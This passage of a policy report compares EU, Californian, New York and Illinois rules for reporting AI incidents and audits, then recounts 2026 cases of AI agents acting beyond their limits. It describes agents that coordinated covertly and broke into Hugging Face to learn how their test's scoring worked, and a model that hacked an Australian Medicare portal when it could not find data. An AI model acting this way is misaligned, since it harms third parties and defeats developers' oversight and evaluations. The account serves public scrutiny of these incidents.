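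Google signed with reservations. It warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

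The code's division into chapters let xAI accept testing and incident deadlines without accepting the copyright rules. The companies' stated reasons suggest that copyright was a greater obstacle than incident reporting, though Meta's objection was broad enough to cover both.

Meta was still bound by Article 55 after refusing to sign the code, but it could argue that some other method of testing or reporting was adequate. The Commission had warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information, because it would know less about how they were complying.

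### Too weak or too strict

Critics in civil society thought the drafters had conceded too much. In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers could attend special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had less access. When the final text appeared, The Future Society, a nonprofit that had taken part in the process, argued that lobbying had weakened it. It objected, among other things, that the AI Office would receive information on a model's risks too late to influence its release. Benifei agreed that developers had "obtained important concessions", but concluded that they now had no excuse for ignoring the code.

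The chairs and vice-chairs defended their chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world, but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal gaps. They asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that if the computing threshold stayed the same, hundreds of models could pass it within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced.

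The industry's complaint that the code exceeds the law is strongest on external evaluation. Article 55 requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but does not mention outside evaluators. The Act mentions them only in its introductory recitals, which allow for "internal or independent external testing". The code's defenders can reply that a company's own evaluation may be inadequate for the most dangerous risks, and that companies can choose another way to comply. The industry's complaint is compatible with the complaint that the code was weakened during drafting, because the first compares the code with Article 55 and the second compares it with an earlier draft.

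The issue matters most for companies that have not signed the code. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act itself. If that reading prevails, Meta gained less by refusing to sign the code than it may have hoped.

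### The delayed rule for high-risk systems

Unlike the code, Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, who report to national authorities instead of the AI Office. For example, if software that screens job applicants illegally rejected women, its provider would report the breach of their rights in the country where it happened. The deadlines are set by law, so they apply whether or not a company has signed the code.

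The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are the latest it may report, counted from when it learns of the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that a company may send an incomplete report first. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the Commission's draft proposed that companies in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights.

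The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In 2025, European companies asked for a two-year pause and were refused. A year later, they got much of what they wanted for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

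The most detailed binding deadlines do not apply yet. The duty in Article 55 already applies but doesn't set a number of days, so for now the deadlines come from a code that companies can decline to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer to a request for information or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a remedy, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

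The office doing this work is small. The chairs had called for 100 people in its AI safety unit, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36.

The first requests for information went out within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

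Before August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The duty to report already applied, but the European Commission could not yet enforce it. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI filed a formal report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not file one on an episode in May in which, independent researchers say, its agents tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm that claim. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act leaves room for such a reading because it does not make clear how severe an incident must be.

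Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a Commission spokesman who was asked about the website confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv writes that OpenAI never reported that case. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. He declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the code's deadline.

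The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, could not independently confirm the Euronews report.

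On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A shorter reporting deadline would not fix the other problem she raised, that the developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

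The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Several lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. But a Commission official says the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

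Signatories of the code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act to activities that it exempts. If the lawyers are right, the five-day deadline for cyberattacks would not bind companies in many of the cases that prompted the Commission's questions.

In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the escapes as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could cause a dispute with Washington,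 since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

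## US state laws on incident reports and audits, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the first American laws that bind frontier developers came from the states. A state legislature must pass a bill before its session ends, and the governor must then sign or veto it within a set period. By then lawmakers have often gone home and cannot send a revised bill until the next session, so the governor can make something close to a final offer on the bill's terms.

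### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the last days of its 2024 session, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline. An override was unlikely, because California's legislators have not overridden a veto in more than four decades. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Anthropic had won some amendments and then written that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

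Newsom probably objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its threshold. He complained that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Lawmakers could treat the report as a guide to what he would sign. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 followed the governor's blueprint, which put standard disclosures ahead of prescriptive controls.

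| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Included | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Included | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Published safety plan | Included | Kept |
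| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Kept |

Most of the provisions that became law require companies to disclose information, while those that were dropped would have let outsiders check companies' work or kept some models off the market. SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Officials may therefore learn of a danger before the public can use the model, though they depend on the developer's own judgment of it.

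The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, describes major amendments made on 5 September 2025, eight days before the last vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. It said it preferred federal rules, but argued that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or agreed to federal testing. SB 53 includes a much narrower provision that lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

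### How New York's bill changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required annual safety reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the technology industry lobbied against the bill, Governor Hochul proposed scaling it back, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025).

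A New York governor can sign a bill as it stands in return for a promise that lawmakers will pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, to change it. Hochul had this option and Newsom did not. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that she has used this process actively. It lets the governor and lawmakers negotiate wording for months after the session ends, with a deadline at the end of the year.

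Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate in the talks, with the governor treating her proposal as her best offer and legislators unable to accept so much weakening. In the final deal, Hochul got a text based largely on California's, without the ban on risky releases, and maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline. They also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law and collect fees from developers to cover its costs, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

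Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order may have strengthened the legislators' position, since a veto that week would have looked like obedience to the federal government. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

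### What companies must report in California and New York

The two states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, even if it causes no harm, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

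An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without injuring anyone will therefore usually fall outside the definition, unless it causes enormous damage or also deceives its developer. This helps explain California's view that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
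| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summaries | Yearly report on AI safety |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The European code also requires the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement.

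California keeps incident reports confidential, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York State Senate claims in its announcement that the RAISE Act gives wider access to incident reports than California's law does.

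Accounts differ on when New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. Berman and Oberfield quote wording that starts it when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. But according to the State Senate's announcement, a developer must report whenever it reasonably believes one has occurred, and Route Fifty lists this as a concession that legislators won. The second reading is much stricter, because engineers may have good reason to suspect an incident days before they can confirm it.

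### Illinois brings back the audit

California and New York both dropped outside audits before their laws were final, but Illinois revived them in SB 315. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the state's House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026 and that Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it. Because he had already committed, opponents had little to bargain over before his signing deadline. He signed the bill on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

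Illinois requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

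*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own published standards. An auditor could catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it. But a company with weak standards could pass easily, so the audit adds to the incentive that SB 53 already gives companies to keep their promises vague.

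Large developers have not fought audits as hard as might be expected. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo of Silicon Valley named third-party auditing, disclosure and transparency as points on which these developers and safety advocates already agreed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside testers, so a general duty to be audited would cost them less than it would cost a competitor that does not. Anthropic's argument for SB 53 also applies to audits, because a company that pays for checks has an interest in making its rivals pay for them. An audit may also reassure customers or help a company show a court that it took care.

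The critics' main worry is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his state was considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said lawmakers first have to decide what an AI audit measures and against which standard.

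Two California bills of the 2025–26 session, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models gain a defense against lawsuits over harm those models cause. The defense would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. If an auditor certified a model by mistake, a person injured by it might then find it harder to win a case against the developer.

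### Federal pressure without a federal law

Dougherty (2026) reports that three large states had similar laws by summer 2026, and that legislators estimated those states made up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three. Many companies and the Trump administration would prefer a single federal standard. Replacing state law with federal law is called preemption, and under the Constitution a valid act of Congress prevails over a conflicting state statute.

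Congress has twice rejected proposals that would have preempted state AI laws without replacing them with comparable rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

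President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, made the same legal argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025).

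The order itself seems to repeal nothing, but the administration has influenced state laws anyway. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later won a Senate seat, defeating a sitting Republican in the primary with 69.5% of the vote.

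Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 law covered AI systems beyond frontier models, and the state had other reasons to rewrite it. The three frontier laws have so far survived the pressure. Their sponsors had the advantage of supportive governors and a text that some developers had already accepted.

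### The trade offered in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page discussion draft that offered binding federal rules in return for a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Both the audit requirement and the freeze would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

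Two industry groups supported the draft, while critics of its preemption clause included the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the freeze in court against other state measures.

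The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The one on frontier models, introduced on 23 July, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This matches New York's deadline, whereas the June draft had allowed 15 days, as California does. A supporter of the bill cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week, but the text is dated 22 July, so the escape is unlikely to have shaped much of it.

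The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California does. The two lists are similar, except that the bill counts a loss of control or any unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. It does not define loss of control, but an agent that left its test environment and hacked another company would have a good chance of qualifying.

It requires two kinds of outside checks. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, not only whether the developer follows them. It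 would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

However, the standard of adequacy is loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether they do. The licensed organizations would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Immunity may be necessary to attract evaluators, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small one, but it removes a reason to be careful. The bill relies on the threat of losing the license to keep them careful.

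Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke the reporting or audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating a suspension order would bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says no other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which gives developers some protection. Neither California nor New York kept a power to stop a model in its final law.

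In return, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing state laws would survive. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for violations.

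### One national rule or several

One argument for a single national rule is that a company operating nationwide may otherwise face different definitions, deadlines and forms in every state that passes a law. Schruers argues that this burdens small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states. His trade group estimates that preempting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

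These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for the frontier laws. The largest duties apply to a few companies with revenues above $500 million, and those companies can meet every state's reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one. Schruers' clearest example of a real conflict concerned laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do it. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not yet conflict in a comparable way. But if ten more states added audits with different standards, a developer might have to pay for several examinations of the same model.

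A better argument for federal rules is that states have limited means to deal with the risks. A state emergency office cannot easily compare an incident with classified intelligence or warn a foreign government. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not used its chance to act, and that states can test different approaches and respond quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. The record partly supports him, because Illinois restored audits within months of New York leaving them out, and the FRONTIER Act borrowed from all three states. But the states' approaches have been rather similar. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, including the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported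 to the state. On this point, a federal rule could be stricter than any existing state law.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that New York, like California, lets officials accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. A good federal standard could reduce duplicate reports without forcing either state to give up its law.

### After the November 2026 elections

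In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As a result, Trahan no longer needed to offer as much preemption to get a bill through the House.

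On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him.

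Under a federal floor, the industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain, because any state could still add duties. State and federal laws would also be difficult to compare. A state law might set a longer reporting deadline than the federal law but define incidents more broadly, and somebody would have to decide whether to compare the two laws item by item or as a whole. If courts compared them item by item, developers would have to follow whichever law was stricter on each item.

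The Democrats also lack the votes to pass such a law alone. Senate rules normally require 60 votes to end debate, so they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. He wants a national standard that limits the states, which a floor would not do. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI bill within 12 months, and Butler did not expect one to become law in that time. The current FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect.

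## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they were disclosed

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into computer systems without permission. Few of these cases clearly fell under a reporting law, so the developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

### Who found out first

In early July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with many agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face that about 700 of them joined. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

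Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* still described the three as unidentified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have.

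Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for almost two months. An outside laboratory was running the test and may also have been able to report them, but the reporting laws place that duty on the developer.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unintended ways, but said they had reached only public information. Transluce, a research laboratory, found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack a Department of Education website. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Transluce also found uncontrolled agent activity on government websites in five states, including California, New York and Illinois, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI. A state with a reporting law may therefore learn from researchers that it was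 itself a target.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack itself. OpenAI took at least four weeks to notify the Australian government of a break-in that nobody in Australia had noticed. The two cases are not a fair test because the Hugging Face attack was much larger, but they suggest that outside detection speeds up disclosure.

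### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program Medicare. OpenAI discovered the break-in during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack.

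Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show much of what happened next. The dates below, in Australian Eastern time, come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
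| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national AI and cybersecurity bodies |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches Australia from New York |

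Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent entered the portal, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. It was still 9 September in California, so the gap in a single time zone was just under 83 days.

The delay after discovery matters more for reporting rules. OpenAI has said only that it found the break-in in mid-August, but the tabled documents show its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days, and at most 40 if it discovered the break-in in August.

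OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The notice still does not seem to have been fully accurate. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Waiting a month for certainty is harder to justify if the first report is likely to need correcting anyway.

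Albanese criticized both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways to disclose such incidents. But the government caused some of the delay, as the message took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

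On 16 September, before the public knew of the Medicare case, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention the Australian portal. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though it aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Full disclosure may therefore take longest in cases with outside victims.

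### The same case under three reporting clocks

The table applies the European, Californian and New York deadlines to the Medicare case and shows that the number of days allowed for reporting can matter little. This is an exercise, not a finding that OpenAI broke any law. It assumes OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| | European code | California | New York |
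|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline, counted from 12 August | 17 August | 27 August | 15 August |
| Days from that deadline to the email of 10 September | 24 | 14 | 26 |
| Deadline, if counted from the break-in | 24 June | 4 July | 22 June |
| Reportable incident? | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| In force in August 2026? | Yes, but signing is optional | Yes | No |
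| Who receives the report | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

OpenAI's email would have missed all three deadlines, but the incident probably would not have been reportable in California or New York. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published about the case suggests that the model deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could argue that a break-in exposing aggregate statistics and no patient records was not serious.

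OpenAI also found agent activity at three other Australian public bodies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. Defining a reportable incident to include every such attempt would produce many reports of little importance, but a definition based on damage would exclude evidence of repeated attempts to break in.

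The result also depends on when New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. If it begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, OpenAI could say that it finished checking on 9 September and reported within a day. If a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, the internal record of 12 August would be strong evidence that the period had begun by then.

A reporting deadline counted from the break-in would have passed weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in. Such a deadline would punish a company for an unavoidable delay, but it would also give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If that monitoring had been in place in June, even a deadline counted from discovery would have led to a report in June or early July.

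None of the three rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A report filed on time would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York, whereas the 1986 nuclear convention requires notice to the countries that an accident may affect. Foreign victims may benefit more from a requirement to notify them than from a shorter reporting deadline.

It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies. The model was internal and in training and evaluation, so the dispute over the Act's research exemption would arise again, and the harm occurred outside Europe. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

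### What outside investigators could see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' behavior while its own investigation was under way. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company over three visits. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked.

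The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It allowed a second visit so that the team could ask about the data and run more experiments, and a third after the team noted that the records it had received were incomplete. The investigators thus got better access by objecting, although OpenAI had no duty to grant it.

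OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July and could remove any nonpublic information from the published text, except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. The investigators could say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they said it had not. This gave readers some protection against a misleading report, but OpenAI made the final decision about what to keep secret.

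Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, claiming that the company had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He also complained that the investigators could not query the internal model responsible for most of the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behavior. What the company knew and when matters most under any law whose deadlines run from discovery, but this was outside the scope of the only independent investigation inside OpenAI.

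### Subpoenas, a hearing and California's lawsuit

Public authorities began asking for the missing information. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's Attorney General announced a separate subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

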